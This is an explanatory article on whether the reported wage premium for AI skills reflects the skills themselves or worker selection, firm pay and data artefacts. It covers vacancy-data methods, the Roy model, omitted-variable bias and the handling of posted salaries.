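# The wage premium for AI skills: separating returns to skill from worker selection and firm pay

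## What the AI wage premium measures and what could produce it

The AI wage premium is the difference in pay between jobs or workers with AI skills and a stated comparison group. Economists and consultancies mostly estimate it from vacancy data, which are records of job advertisements, usually collected online, that give the employer, job title, place, requirements and sometimes the pay. AI skills are either AI developer skills (such as machine learning), which are used to build AI systems, or AI user skills (such as prompting a chatbot), which are used to work with AI tools.

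Published estimates vary widely. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the consultancy PwC, gives a widely quoted premium of 62%, based on more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories. The previous edition, *The Fearless Future* (2025), put it at 56%. *Beyond The Buzz* (2025), from the labour-market data company Lightcast, gives 28% for the United States. *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2023), by a team centred on the University of Oxford, gives 23% for the United Kingdom. All four used advertisements gathered by Lightcast, so the estimates differ because of country, period and method, not data supplier.

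### What an advertisement contains

Lightcast collects advertisements every day from thousands of job boards, newspapers and employers' websites. It removes duplicates and sorts the rest by place, industry, occupation and required skills, using a catalogue of more than 32,000 skills. Over 300 of these count as AI skills, and an advertisement that mentions any of them is classed as an "AI job". The category includes an advertisement for a machine learning engineer as well as one for a customer service agent that mentions ChatGPT once.

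The posted wage is the pay or pay range stated in the advertisement, not what the person hired earns. An employer sets it before meeting any candidate. The recruit may negotiate, and part of the pay may never appear in the advertisement. The trade publication Human Resources Director (2026) reports in *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium* that employers are paying AI premiums through bonuses and performance pools while their pay bands lag behind. Many advertisements give no pay. In the British data of Bone and colleagues, only about 39% stated a salary. Bone and colleagues treat the posted wage as a sign of what a company is willing to pay for a set of requirements, and accept that the final salary may differ.

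Lightcast also cautions that employers leave out skills they take for granted, and that an advertisement is recruitment marketing and need not correspond to one real vacancy. Vacancy data also describe only the workers employers would like to have, not actual workers, which is easy to forget when reading headlines about "workers with AI skills".

### From two groups of advertisements to a percentage

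The crudest measure of the premium divides the average posted wage for AI jobs by the average for other jobs. Burleigh (2026), in *Despite fears AI will kill jobs, 72% of bosses say they’ll actually*, cites LinkedIn figures of about $177,000 for the average American AI posting and roughly $80,000 for other roles, which works out to a gap of 121%. This calculation compares AI engineers with all other job seekers, including cooks and cashiers.

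A wage regression makes the same comparison while holding chosen characteristics equal. Bone and colleagues fitted this equation to 899,160 British advertisements that stated pay:

log(wage) = β₀ + β₁ × AI + β₂ × education + β₃ × experience + fixed effects + error

Each observation is one advertisement. The variable AI equals 1 if the advertisement lists at least one of 157 AI skills and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ is the average difference in log pay between advertisements with and without AI skills, after controlling for required education, required experience and the fixed effects.

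Economists use the logarithm because pay differences tend to be proportional: an extra £3,000 on £30,000 and an extra £6,000 on £60,000 are both 10%. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of pay. Small gaps in log points are almost the same as percentages, and larger ones drift away from them:

2 log points: exp(0.02) − 1 = 2.0%; 23 log points: exp(0.23) − 1 = 25.9%

The Oxford team's coefficient is 0.23, so the "23%" of the headlines is really 23 log points, or about 26%.

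A fixed effect is a separate intercept, in other words a separate starting level of pay, for each firm, job title or worker, so that the regression makes comparisons only within it. Suppose that firm A posts nine AI advertisements at £60,000 and one other at £58,000, while firm B posts one AI advertisement at £32,000 and nine others at £31,000. The AI advertisements average £57,200 and the rest £33,700, a gap of 70%. Inside each firm the gap is tiny:

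firm A: 60,000 / 58,000 = 1.034; firm B: 32,000 / 31,000 = 1.032

A regression with a fixed effect for each firm gives a premium of about 3%. The other 67 percentage points arose because the higher-paying firm posted most of the AI advertisements.

Bone and colleagues included fixed effects for year, twelve regions, sixteen industries and nine occupational groups, but none for employers or job titles. British AI advertisements offer around 75% more than the average, or 56 log points. Controlling for experience and these fixed effects reduces the gap to 26 log points, and adding required education reduces it to 23. But the occupational groups are very broad. Professional occupations, for example, include nurses and teachers as well as software developers.

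### What each headline figure compares

| Source | Advertisements with AI skills | Comparison group | What the method holds equal | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2026 edition | At least one AI skill; 27 countries and territories | No AI skill, same sector | Sector | 62% |
| PwC, 2025 edition | At least one of 376 AI skills; 24 countries and territories | No AI skill, same occupation | Country and occupation | 56% |
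| Lightcast | At least one of over 300 AI skills; United States | No AI skill, any occupation | Nothing | 28% |
| Bone and colleagues | At least one of 157 AI skills; United Kingdom, 2018 to mid-2024 | No AI skill | Education, experience, year, region, industry, broad occupation | 23 log points (26%) |

For its 2026 figure, PwC split the job advertisements in each of 16 sectors into those that require at least one AI skill and those that require none, then calculated the percentage difference between the two groups' average salaries. The average across sectors is 62%. Among the eight sector groups that PwC charts, the premium ranges from 16% in government to 118% in consumer markets. PwC describes this as a comparison of "similar workers who differ only in whether they possess AI skills" and gives the example of two lawyers, but acknowledges in the same passage that the estimates do not control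 for education, experience or location. They do not control for occupation either, so the comparison within professional services can include a data scientist in one group and a receptionist in the other.

PwC sorts job advertisements by the skills they list, not by their titles. An advertisement for an accountant that asks for prompt engineering therefore belongs to the AI group, even though its title doesn't mention AI. *The AI wage premium hit 62%* (Smith, 2026), a trade press article, wrongly says that the premium attaches to job titles that name AI explicitly. Its opening paragraph more accurately refers to roles that ask for AI skills by name.

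PwC presents the 62% as a rise from 57% the year before, though its 2025 edition gave that earlier figure as 56%. The two years' figures measure different things, because the 2025 method, according to that edition's appendix, compared advertisements within the same occupation, while the 2026 method compares them within the same sector. The earlier jump, from 25% in the 2024 edition to 56%, has a similar problem, because Lightcast had meanwhile enlarged its list of AI skills, so more advertisements counted as AI jobs. The list that PwC printed in 2025 includes deep learning and computer vision, but also optical character recognition and programmatic media buying.

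Lightcast's 28% is the simplest of the four estimates. It compares pay in all American job advertisements that list an AI skill with pay in all those that don't. The company equates the gap to roughly $18,000 a year, which implies a salary of about $64,000 in the comparison group. The gap is 43% for advertisements that list two or more AI skills. The calculation doesn't adjust for the kind of job, although information technology and computer science accounted for 49% of AI advertisements in 2024.

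PwC compares salaries within sectors and Lightcast makes no adjustment, yet PwC finds a gap more than twice as large. The two cover different countries and may also calculate the gap differently. PwC averages salaries, while Lightcast charts medians, which a few very high salaries hardly affect. An average across sectors can also give a sector with few AI advertisements, such as consumer markets, as much weight as one with many.

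For a closer comparison, PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) puts the British premium at 34.2%, up from 11% a year earlier. The Oxford estimate lies between these two figures, but it pools six and a half years and adjusts for far more factors. The market price of a skill could hardly triple in twelve months, and the mix of advertisements also changed. PwC counted 65.8% more AI user roles and 21.6% more developer roles than the year before.

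### Five explanations for the gap

A gap in posted wages can come from several sources at once, the most direct being the skill itself. An employer may pay more for someone who can build or use AI systems because that person produces more and few people can do it. Bone and colleagues argue that demand for these skills has outrun supply and pushed wages up. PwC argues that scarcity alone cannot be enough, since experts in medieval calligraphy are also scarce but are not highly paid. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, which Burleigh reports, 72% of managers planned to raise pay for recruits with relevant AI skills. If the skill itself explains the gap, the same person in the same job at the same firm would earn more after learning it.

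The premium may also arise because employers who ask for AI skills are looking for better workers in general. Someone who has taught herself machine learning may also be good at mathematics, quick to learn and ambitious, and people like that tend to earn more in any job. Economists call the part of pay that a person carries from job to job the worker effect. Selection refers to systematic differences between the people who enter AI jobs and those in the comparison group. The people at the top of the field are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars* (Royle, 2026) reports that millennials hold 60% of the top AI jobs, that most of these millennials are men, and that the best-paid AI managers typically have a degree. Vacancy data can show whether an advertisement asks for a degree, but not how able the person hired is.

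Differences between firms could also produce a premium. Some employers pay all their staff well, and economists call this part of pay the firm effect. If those employers also adopted AI early, their advertisements will make up more of the AI group and raise its average, as in the example of firms A and B. NextChapter's *AI Skills Salary Premium*, a small tabulation by a commercial careers site, gives a rough idea of how much the make-up of the groups can matter. Its raw gap of 46.7% falls to 19.8% among postings with the same function, level and industry, and the site names bigger employers and more senior roles as reasons for the difference. Some researchers compare advertisements within one firm and one job title.

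Jobs that require AI skills also tend to require many other skills. British AI job advertisements list 15 or 16 skills on average, according to Bone and colleagues, against about five in the market as a whole. Lightcast found that eight of the ten most common skills in American AI job advertisements are unrelated to AI, including communication, management, leadership and research. An employer sets one salary for the whole set of skills a job requires, known as its skill bundle. That salary also reflects seniority. Lightcast notes that advertisements with a single AI skill are often for senior roles in which AI supports expertise that the person already has. For example, most of the salary for a head of marketing who is familiar with generative AI is for the senior marketing role.

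Finally, pay may make up for the conditions of the job. Employers have to offer more for work that is stressful, insecure or tied to an expensive city. They could also have to pay more for AI jobs if the skills go out of date quickly, as Lightcast expects of technical skills tied to current models, because workers then have to keep retraining. Good conditions can also take the place of pay. In the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality*, a member of the Oxford team reports that American AI job advertisements are about twice as likely as others to offer parental leave and about three times as likely to offer remote work. If workers accept somewhat lower salaries in return, the gap in advertised salaries understates how much better these jobs are. Alternatively, employers that offer these benefits may just be more generous in general.

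### Why the answer matters for training

Sellers and reporters of AI training tend to read the premium as the raise a learner can expect. Lightcast calls its 28% premium an "immediate, quantifiable ROI" and tells colleges they can promise students concrete financial outcomes. Shibu (2025) titled an article *You Can Get Paid $18,000 More a Year By Adding AI Skills*. The article for the World Economic Forum describes the Oxford estimate as a gap between "otherwise comparable candidates", although the estimate compares advertisements. These readings are correct only if the skill itself produces the whole gap.

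How much an AI skill raises pay determines how quickly a worker recovers the price of training. If a worker who earns $64,000 takes a $5,000 course and the skill is worth 28%, the raise covers the fee in under four months, before tax. If the skill is worth 2%, the raise is about $1,300 a year and covering the fee takes nearly four years, by which time the tools taught in the course may be obsolete.

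The learner's best choice also depends on the source of the rest of the premium. If it comes from well-paying firms, the course pays off only when it helps the worker get into one of them, perhaps by winning an interview, an effect that researchers have tested with experiments on applications. If it reflects the ability of workers who were already unusually able, an ordinary learner will finish the course with a certificate and much the same market wage. If it comes from management experience or the rest of the skill bundle, the $5,000 may be better spent on those. And if it compensates for constant retraining, the cost of that retraining will offset some of the higher salary.

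The pay gain from moving to a better-paying firm does not apply when an employer trains existing staff, because those workers stay where they are. A government that subsidises courses also has to consider how many people it trains. Well-paying firms have a limited number of posts, so training more people to compete for them may change who gets the posts without raising the pay.

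## Choosing which causal effect to estimate

An employer drafting a job advertisement, a manager setting pay for existing staff and a worker considering a course may all ask what an AI skill is worth, but they need different numbers. Most studies that report a premium do not specify which of these numbers they estimate. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) points out that most research on the subject rests on correlations found in advertisements, CVs or pay records. A researcher can compute such a correlation without deciding what it should measure. Researchers should define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method, because a control variable that one estimand requires can bias the estimate of another.

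### The wage equation

Labour economists often describe a person's pay with an equation of this form:

log(pay) = worker effect + firm effect + r₁ × skill₁ + r₂ × skill₂ + … + r_AI × AI skill + error

The worker effect is the part of log pay that a person would carry to any job, and the firm effect is the part that an employer pays everyone. Each r is the change in log pay that comes with one more unit of a skill when everything else in the equation stays the same. The error covers whatever remains, such as luck in bargaining. If a person's worker effect is 0.20 above average, their firm's effect is 0.10 above average and their AI skill is worth 0.05, they earn exp(0.35), or 1.42, times as much as an average worker without the skill at an average firm.

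The skill terms come from A. D. Roy's 1951 model. Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, writes the wage in that model as the worker's skills, each multiplied by its market price. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis added separate worker and firm effects in 1999. Portugal, Reis and colleagues (2023), in *What lies behind returns to schooling*, fitted that version to Portuguese records of 6.4 million workers and 704,000 firms. Estimating the two effects requires records that follow workers from one employer to another.

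The equation assumes that the AI skill has the same proportional return for every worker at every firm, and that no worker suits one employer unusually well. Portugal and colleagues found that such matches contribute very little to the return to schooling. They could contribute more to the return to AI skills, because a firm with no data to analyse has little use for machine learning.

### Three effects of an AI skill on pay

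Suppose an insurance company is about to advertise for a claims analyst and is considering adding "experience with machine learning" to the requirements. The *offer effect* is the difference between the pay it would post with that requirement and the pay it would post without it, holding fixed the employer, the job, the rest of the advertisement and the general ability of the person the company hopes to hire. General ability must be held fixed because a company may ask for machine learning partly because it expects the phrase to attract more able applicants, and extra pay for their general ability is not a payment for machine learning.

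The *same-job effect* is what an analyst already at the company gains if she learns machine learning and stays in her post. Her worker effect, the firm effect and her other skills are the same before and after, so they cancel out:

log pay after − log pay before = r_AI + change in error

The effect of a skill on a current employee's pay can differ from the offer effect. A company may have to pay the market price to hire an outsider with the skill, yet give its own analyst no raise for it until she threatens to leave. Job advertisements don't show her pay because they record only offers to new recruits.

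The *full effect* is what the same analyst gains when the skill also lets her move to a better employer or occupation:

log pay after − log pay before = r_AI + (new firm effect − old firm effect) + gain from a better-paid occupation + change in error

Someone deciding whether to pay for a course normally wants the full effect. A manager revising salaries for existing staff wants the same-job effect, and an employer writing a job advertisement wants the offer effect. Of the three, vacancy data come closest to measuring the offer effect.

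### When the employer is part of the effect

A confounder influences both pay and whether the AI skill is present, creating a pay gap that the skill did not cause. For the offer effect, the employer is a confounder, as in the example of firms A and B. Occupation is another, since software developers earned good salaries long before employers asked them to work with chatbots. A researcher estimating the offer effect should therefore compare advertisements from the same employer for the same kind of work.

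The employer and the occupation are partly channels, or mediators, of the full effect, because the skill raises pay by changing them. Suppose the claims analyst learns machine learning and moves to a bank that pays everyone 10% more. That 10% is part of her gain from learning the skill, but comparing her with her new colleagues hides it because they receive it too.

Research on education suggests how much of a return a study can miss by holding workplace and occupation fixed. Portugal and colleagues used changes in Portuguese compulsory schooling, which made some people stay in school longer for reasons unrelated to their ability. They found that 30% of the return to education came through access to better-paying workplaces and 12% through better-paying occupations, so an estimate that held both fixed would have missed 42% of the return. Engbom and Moser, in *Returns to Education through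 Access to Higher-Paying Firms*, studied graduates of public institutions in Ohio and attributed up to a quarter of the pay premium for higher degrees to pay differences between firms. Their figure is less secure because they did not account for worker effects, and abler graduates may have joined higher-paying firms regardless of the degree.

Randomised trials of job training come closer to the case of an AI course. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four American evaluations of programmes that train low-income adults for particular industries, including information technology. A lottery decided which eligible applicants got a place, so those who got one and those who didn't were alike at the start. In the three evaluations with a long follow-up, the first group still earned 12% to 34% more than the second in the latest year. At Per Scholas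 in New York, where participants received 15 weeks of technology training, earnings were 26% higher in the second year.

Most of this gain came from moving people into better-paid kinds of work, not simply from getting more of them into a job. In one of the four evaluations, WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the target industries. A researcher who compared trained and untrained people within the same occupation and industry would have missed much of the gain. However, the trials do not isolate the value of a skill, because the programmes also screened applicants for motivation, coached them and helped place them with employers, and a worker who buys an online course gets none of that.

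Controlling for the job can raise an estimated premium as well as lower it, so an estimate with these controls is not necessarily a safe minimum. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) gives an example from research on trade unions. Among 595 American household heads in 1982, those whose pay was set by a union contract earned 7.4% more than others if the regression left out occupation and industry, and 10.8% more if it included them. The controls raised the premium because union contracts were concentrated in lower-paid manual work, covering 55% of blue-collar workers and 18% of white-collar workers. In a second sample, of 534 workers in 1985, the two estimates differed by only about 1 log point, well within the margin of error.

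Which figure is right depends on whether people chose their occupation before joining a unionised workplace or as a result of joining it. Okubo shows that if both happened, no set of controls in a single snapshot of the labour market gives the total effect. Both probably happen with AI skills. A data analyst is more likely than a nurse to learn machine learning, so earlier occupation is a confounder. But learning it may turn the analyst into a machine learning engineer, so later occupation, the only one a snapshot records, is a channel for the effect.

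Economists call a variable of this kind a "bad control", and many deal with it by dropping it. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) argue in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* that dropping it is often a mistake too. Difference-in-differences compares the change in pay among people affected by an event with the change among people who were not. If pay was already growing faster in some occupations than in others, an estimate that ignores occupation will wrongly include that growth in the effect of the event. Caetano and colleagues propose controlling for the occupation a worker held before the event or, where that is not enough, estimating which occupation the worker would have held without the event.

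They tested their methods on job loss, using a survey that followed 3,231 Americans from 1992 to 2002. Losing a job pushed people into occupations that paid 2.6% less on average than the ones they would otherwise have had. With the new methods, the estimated effect of job loss on earnings was about 30% smaller than with the usual ones, whether or not those controlled for occupation. To apply this to AI skills, a researcher would control for the employer and occupation a worker had before learning the skill. This requires records that follow workers over time, and it works only if the earlier job captures everything that influenced both the decision to learn and later pay.

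### People choose the work that pays them best

We have so far assumed that an AI skill is worth the same to everyone who has it. The Roy model drops that assumption. Roy imagined a society in which people either fish or hunt rabbits, and each person does whichever earns them more. Williams (2015) explains in *Self-selection* that the earnings gap between hunters and fishermen then reflects both the difference that would exist if people were assigned to the two jobs at random and the effect of who chose which.

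An example with four hypothetical workers shows how this applies to AI jobs. Each could earn one salary in AI work and another elsewhere, and each takes the job that pays more.

| Worker | Pay in an AI job | Pay in another job | Gain from the AI job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £52,000 | £40,000 | £12,000 | AI |
| Ben | £55,000 | £50,000 | £5,000 | AI |
| Cara | £42,000 | £45,000 | −£3,000 | Other |
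| Dev | £31,000 | £35,000 | −£4,000 | Other |

A researcher sees only the salaries that people actually earn. Ana and Ben average £53,500 in AI jobs, while Cara and Dev average £40,000 in other jobs, so the observed gap is £13,500. But Ana and Ben would have averaged £45,000 outside AI, so their real gain is £8,500. The remaining £5,000 is how much more they would have earned than Cara and Dev without AI work. Across all four workers, the average gain from AI work is only £2,500, because Cara and Dev would earn an average of £3,500 less in AI jobs.

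Defining an estimand therefore means specifying both an effect and the group of people it applies to. People already in AI jobs probably gain more from them than the average worker would, because those who stood to gain a lot had the most reason to enter. Someone who takes up machine learning after reading about a 56% premium may well be more like Cara than Ana. *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) gives the example of two Norwegian students who both end up studying law, one because it was her first choice and the other because she missed a place in medicine. If people prefer the fields they are relatively good at, the first student should gain more than the second from studying law instead of medicine.

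What matters for the choice is comparative advantage, which is how much better a person does in one field than in another. The most gifted machine learning engineer in the country may work as a trader because trading pays her even more, so people in AI jobs need not be the best at AI. Autor sets out the standard version of the model, in which each person's potential log pay in the two fields follows a normal distribution:

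average log pay of people in AI jobs = μ₁ + (σ₀σ₁ / σᵥ) × (σ₁/σ₀ − ρ) × λ

Here μ₁ is what average pay would be if everyone worked in AI. The spread of potential pay is σ₁ in AI jobs and σ₀ in others, and ρ is the correlation between what people could earn in the two fields. σᵥ is the spread of individual gains from choosing AI. The last term, λ, is positive and grows as fewer people choose AI. The formula for other jobs is the same with the two fields swapped.

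The sign of the bracket shows whether people in AI jobs are better than average at AI work. They are if potential pay varies more in AI than elsewhere, so that talent is better rewarded there, or if talent for AI work is only loosely related to talent for other work. Williams describes the same logic in research on migration, where countries with unequal pay attract people from the top of the skill distribution and those with more equal pay attract people from the bottom.

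If average log pay across all workers would be the same in both fields, with σ₁ = 0.5, σ₀ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5 in the formula, half of all workers choose AI and λ is 0.80. Because workers choose the field that suits them, those in AI jobs earn 0.26 more in log pay than the common average, and those in other jobs earn 0.10 more. The observed gap is therefore 0.16. This overstates the average effect of moving a randomly chosen worker into AI, which is zero, and understates the average gain for workers who chose AI, who earn 0.37 more than they would have in other jobs.

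These formulas assume a normal distribution. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Heckman and Honore, 1990) shows that most of the model's main conclusions also hold for log-concave distributions, a broader family, but gives counterexamples outside it. Wage data alone do not reveal the spread and correlation of potential earnings, because nobody observes what a worker would have earned in the job she turned down.

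Structural models fill the gap by specifying how people choose and then using their choices as evidence. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use an American survey that has tested and followed the same people since 1979. It records their manual, mathematical, technical, verbal and social skills, and their occupations and wages from age 25. In the model, workers weigh each occupation's wage against its other attractions, the cost of switching and what they would learn there. Each worker's pay in each occupation also includes a personal component that the worker knows but the researcher does not.

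That hidden element causes the selection problem, and the model accounts for it by estimating how likely each worker was to choose his occupation. A man with strong mathematics and weak mechanical skills who became a mechanic probably had an unusually good offer. If the hidden elements follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, their average among people who made a given choice is proportional to −log(probability of that choice). Althoff and Reichardt add this term to a wage regression that also includes occupation fixed effects, each worker's skills and how far those skills fall short of what the occupation's tasks require.

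Mathematical and social skills had the highest returns. A 1% increase in mathematical skill raised productivity by about 0.79%, and a 1% increase in social skill raised it by about 0.55%. On a seven-level scale, being one level below a task's requirement in a single skill lowered productivity in that task by 4.3%. The estimates barely changed when a more flexible correction for selection replaced the Gumbel one. But they are returns to general skills before AI, and do not directly measure returns to machine learning or prompting skills. Applying the method to AI skills would require a survey that measures them and records which jobs workers then chose.

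### Selection in data without workers

An advertisement contains no worker. Nobody has yet chosen the job, so the Roy model does not apply to vacancy data in its usual form, and the worker effect drops out of the wage equation. What takes its place is the quality of worker the employer has in mind:

log(posted wage) = firm effect + returns to listed skills + pay for the quality of worker sought + error

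An employer may intend to interview only people with first-class degrees and a record of finishing difficult projects, and set the salary accordingly, without stating these requirements in the advertisement. If employers have higher standards for AI jobs, the extra pay will look like a return to AI skills. Workers' choices still affect the salary indirectly, because employers know what kind of person the going rate attracts.

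Selection also depends on which firms advertise. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) compares American job advertisements, holding year, industry and state constant. It estimates that the AI premium was roughly 15% to 20% at both small and large firms before late 2022. Afterwards it approached 30% at small and medium-sized firms and rose less at larger ones. Large firms account for 64% of the advertisements, so a pooled average mostly reflects their offers. That average could also change if small firms posted a different share of the AI jobs, even if no employer changed what it pays.

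The remaining source of bias is missing pay data. A regression can use only advertisements that state a salary, and employers choose which ones do. If employers tend to omit pay from advertisements for their best-paid AI jobs, the estimated premium will be too low. If they advertise high salaries to attract scarce engineers but omit pay from ordinary AI vacancies, it will be too high. A firm fixed effect does not remove this bias, because the same firm can publish the pay for one job and withhold it for another.

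### Omitted variables in a worked example

All these problems have the same algebra. Leaving a relevant variable out of a regression changes the coefficient on AI skills by a predictable amount, known as omitted-variable bias:

b_short = b_long + γ × δ

The coefficient without the extra variable is b_short, and the coefficient with it is b_long. The effect of the omitted variable on log pay is γ, and δ is the difference in that variable between advertisements with and without AI skills, after allowing for the controls already in the regression. There is no bias if the variable does not affect pay or if the two groups do not differ in it. The bias can also be negative: if many AI advertisements came from start-ups that offer shares to compensate for low salaries, leaving out the firm would understate the premium.

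The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. In a set of advertisements, those that ask for AI skills offer 0.30 more in log pay (30 log points, or 35%) than those that do not. The gap has four parts:

- 0.10 because higher-paying firms post more of the AI advertisements;
- 0.07 because AI jobs ask for more of other skills and more seniority;
- 0.08 because employers seek better workers for AI jobs in ways the advertisements do not record;
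- 0.05 because of the AI skill itself.

The bias of 0.08 could arise if employers recruiting for AI jobs look for people who are 0.4 standard deviations more able than those they seek for other jobs, and each standard deviation of ability raises log pay by 0.20 (0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08).

| Controls in the regression | Coefficient on AI skills | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 35% |
| Firm fixed effects | 0.20 | 22% |
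| Firm fixed effects, other skills and seniority | 0.13 | 14% |
| All of these and the quality of worker sought, if anyone could observe it | 0.05 | 5% |

The steps are this neat only because the example keeps the four parts separate. In real data, the parts overlap. High-paying firms may want better people in every job they advertise, and firm fixed effects would then also remove some of the difference in worker quality. The order in which a researcher adds the controls therefore affects how much of the gap each seems to explain. Portugal and colleagues avoid this problem with Jonah Gelbach's method, which compares only the shortest and longest regressions and uses the formula above to divide the difference in their estimates among the omitted variables.

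The offer effect in this example is 0.05. The full effect for someone who learns the skill is probably larger, but the table does not contain it. If learning the skill moves workers to firms that pay 0.04 more on average, the full effect is 0.09. Firm fixed effects would exclude the 0.04, while a regression without them would attribute the whole 0.10 to the skill, even though most of it exists because well-paying firms adopted AI sooner.

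Even for the offer effect, perfect records of every advertisement would not show how much of the 0.13 pays for the AI skill and how much pays for better workers. The same advertisements could come from a labour market in which the skill is worth 0.13 and employers look for the same quality of worker in every job, or from one in which the skill is worth nothing and the whole 0.13 pays for better workers. Controlling for required degrees and soft skills might account for some of the hidden differences in worker quality, but the advertisements do not show how much remains. Researchers can calculate limits on the remainder if they assume that it resembles the part they can see, but they need information from outside the advertisements to measure it.

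## Preparing pay and skill data from job advertisements

To compare advertisements with and without AI skills in a regression, a researcher must first reduce each one to a single pay figure and a yes-or-no indicator for AI skills. How the researcher does this can change the premium as much as any control variable. In one large Chinese dataset, changing the treatment of salary ranges cuts the premium from 54% to 1%.

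### Which advertisements state pay

Few American job advertisements stated pay for most of the 2010s. Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023), in *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, found pay in only 14% of them, with 6% giving a single figure and 8% a range. Hazell and Taska (2023), in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, found it in about 20% of the advertisements that Burning Glass (now Lightcast) collected between 2010 and mid-2020. The share has since risen steeply. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put it at 15% before 2018 and about 53% since January 2024 in *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025). Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that the share in June 2026 was 49% in the United States, 57% in Canada, 58% in the United Kingdom and 97%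 in Japan.

Employers that state pay differ systematically from those that don't. In Canada in early 2024, fewer than 30% of advertisements in finance, technology and engineering stated pay, compared with more than 60% in security and cleaning (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2024). The New York economists found that the largest American firms were the least likely to state pay before the law required it. Batra and colleagues found that even when high-wage firms do state pay, they give ranges more often, and the ranges are wider. Many AI jobs are in technology and finance and at large firms, so missing pay affects the AI group more than the comparison group.

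Some of the pay figures in the data may be job boards' estimates rather than employers' own figures. The New York economists mention that certain large boards add such estimates to listings. If a board bases its estimate on job title and place but not the listed skills, two advertisements that differ only in an AI requirement will show the same pay, and the premium will look smaller than it is.

Pay-transparency laws have changed which advertisements enter the data. Colorado began to require a pay range in January 2021, New York City in November 2022, and California and Washington in January 2023. On average, the share of advertisements with pay rose by 20 percentage points in the month a law took effect. *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025) estimates the effect of such laws at 30 points, and *Effects of Pay Transparency Laws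 on the Labor Market* (He and Upmanyu, 2026) estimates it at about 25. About a quarter of the advertisements covered by the laws still omit pay.

A trend in the AI premium can therefore come from new employers entering the sample. *Pay and Beyond* dates a rise in the American premium to late 2022. ChatGPT appeared then, but three of these laws also took effect around then, within about two months of each other. Controlling for state does not solve the problem, because the mix of advertisements that list pay changed within each state.

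The laws also help researchers learn about the missing salaries. Arnold and colleagues found that employers disclosed more pay without changing the skills or education they asked for. A researcher could estimate the AI premium in Colorado just before and just after January 2021. A large jump would suggest that missing pay data had biased the earlier estimate. The laws themselves raised wages, by 1.3% to 3.6% according to Arnold and colleagues and by 1.2% to 1.7% according to He and Upmanyu, but these increases are small compared with most estimates of the AI premium.

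Some pay disclosure laws exempt the highest-paid jobs. Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to state pay in job advertisements since January 2026, and the share doing so had reached 71% by June. But the law exempts jobs that pay more than C$200,000. Suppose three AI jobs pay C$120,000, C$160,000 and C$240,000, and comparable jobs pay C$100,000. The AI jobs pay 73% more on average, but if the employer with the best-paid job uses the exemption, the gap in the data is 40%.

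### From a range to one number

Most advertisements that state pay give a range, and researchers usually take the midpoint. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, do this for American advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Hazell and Taska instead drop advertisements that give a range, which removes 63% of the advertisements with pay.

Whether we use the minimum, midpoint or maximum of the advertised range matters when AI jobs have wider ranges. If an ordinary job offers £40,000 to £50,000 and an AI job offers £45,000 to £75,000, the premium is 12.5% at the minimum, 33% at the midpoint and 50% at the maximum. The right figure depends on where in the range the employer expects to hire, which the advertisement does not show. The law can also affect the width of ranges. Ontario forbids ranges wider than C$50,000 (BNN Bloomberg, *The death of the salary guessing game*, 2026), so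 a well-paid job there may have a narrower range than the same job elsewhere. Even so, the median range in Ontario widened from 16% to 18% in a year, perhaps because employers who were reluctant to disclose pay did so as vaguely as they could.

Researchers also have to put hourly, monthly and annual pay on one scale. Koll and colleagues divide annual salaries by 2,080 hours, which assumes 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. By this method, a machine learning engineer on $150,000 a year earns $72 an hour, but if she works 50 hours a week, she actually earns $58. They compare salaried jobs only with other salaried jobs, but this does not correct the error if AI staff work longer hours than other salaried staff.

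Some employers pay their AI premium through bonuses and shares, which are harder to recover from advertisements. If an AI job pays a £60,000 salary and a 20% bonus, and another job pays a £57,000 salary and a 5% bonus, the gap in base pay is 5% but the gap in total pay is 20%. Some advertisements state base pay and others total pay, and Hazell and Taska's sample contains both. Evidence on performance pay among AI programmers has to come from worker records.

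### How closely posted pay follows actual pay

Hazell and Taska tested posted wages against the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. They averaged posted pay by state, industry or occupation in each quarter and compared it with the average pay of people who had just started a job. Across states, new hires earn about 1% more where posted pay is 1% higher (a coefficient of 1.06). Results for industries and occupations are similar. They explain this by arguing that between 30% and 65% of American workers accept the pay on offer without bargaining, and that advertisements are expensive and short-lived, so employers have little reason to leave outdated pay in them.

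Batra and colleagues are much more pessimistic about posted wages, which they found to be 40% above official wage data in low-wage occupations and 20% below them in high-wage ones. If a cleaner earns $15 an hour and a lawyer $60, advertisements would show $21 and $48, so the lawyer would seem to earn 2.3 times as much as the cleaner instead of four times as much. Since AI jobs are mostly in high-wage occupations, a comparison across occupations would understate their pay advantage.

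The two findings are hard to reconcile, because a coefficient near 1 across occupations would be unlikely if posted pay were distorted that much. Differences between the samples may explain some of the discrepancy. Hazell and Taska kept only wages posted as a single figure, for jobs that an employer advertised in more than one quarter. This left about 0.8% of all American vacancies, which they reweighted to match the national mix of occupations. Their result supports using posted pay for averages over large groups. Neither team checked whether the posted pay gap between AI jobs and other jobs in the same occupation matches the gap in what new hires earn, which is the comparison that matters most for the AI premium.

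### A premium that disappears when range width is held fixed

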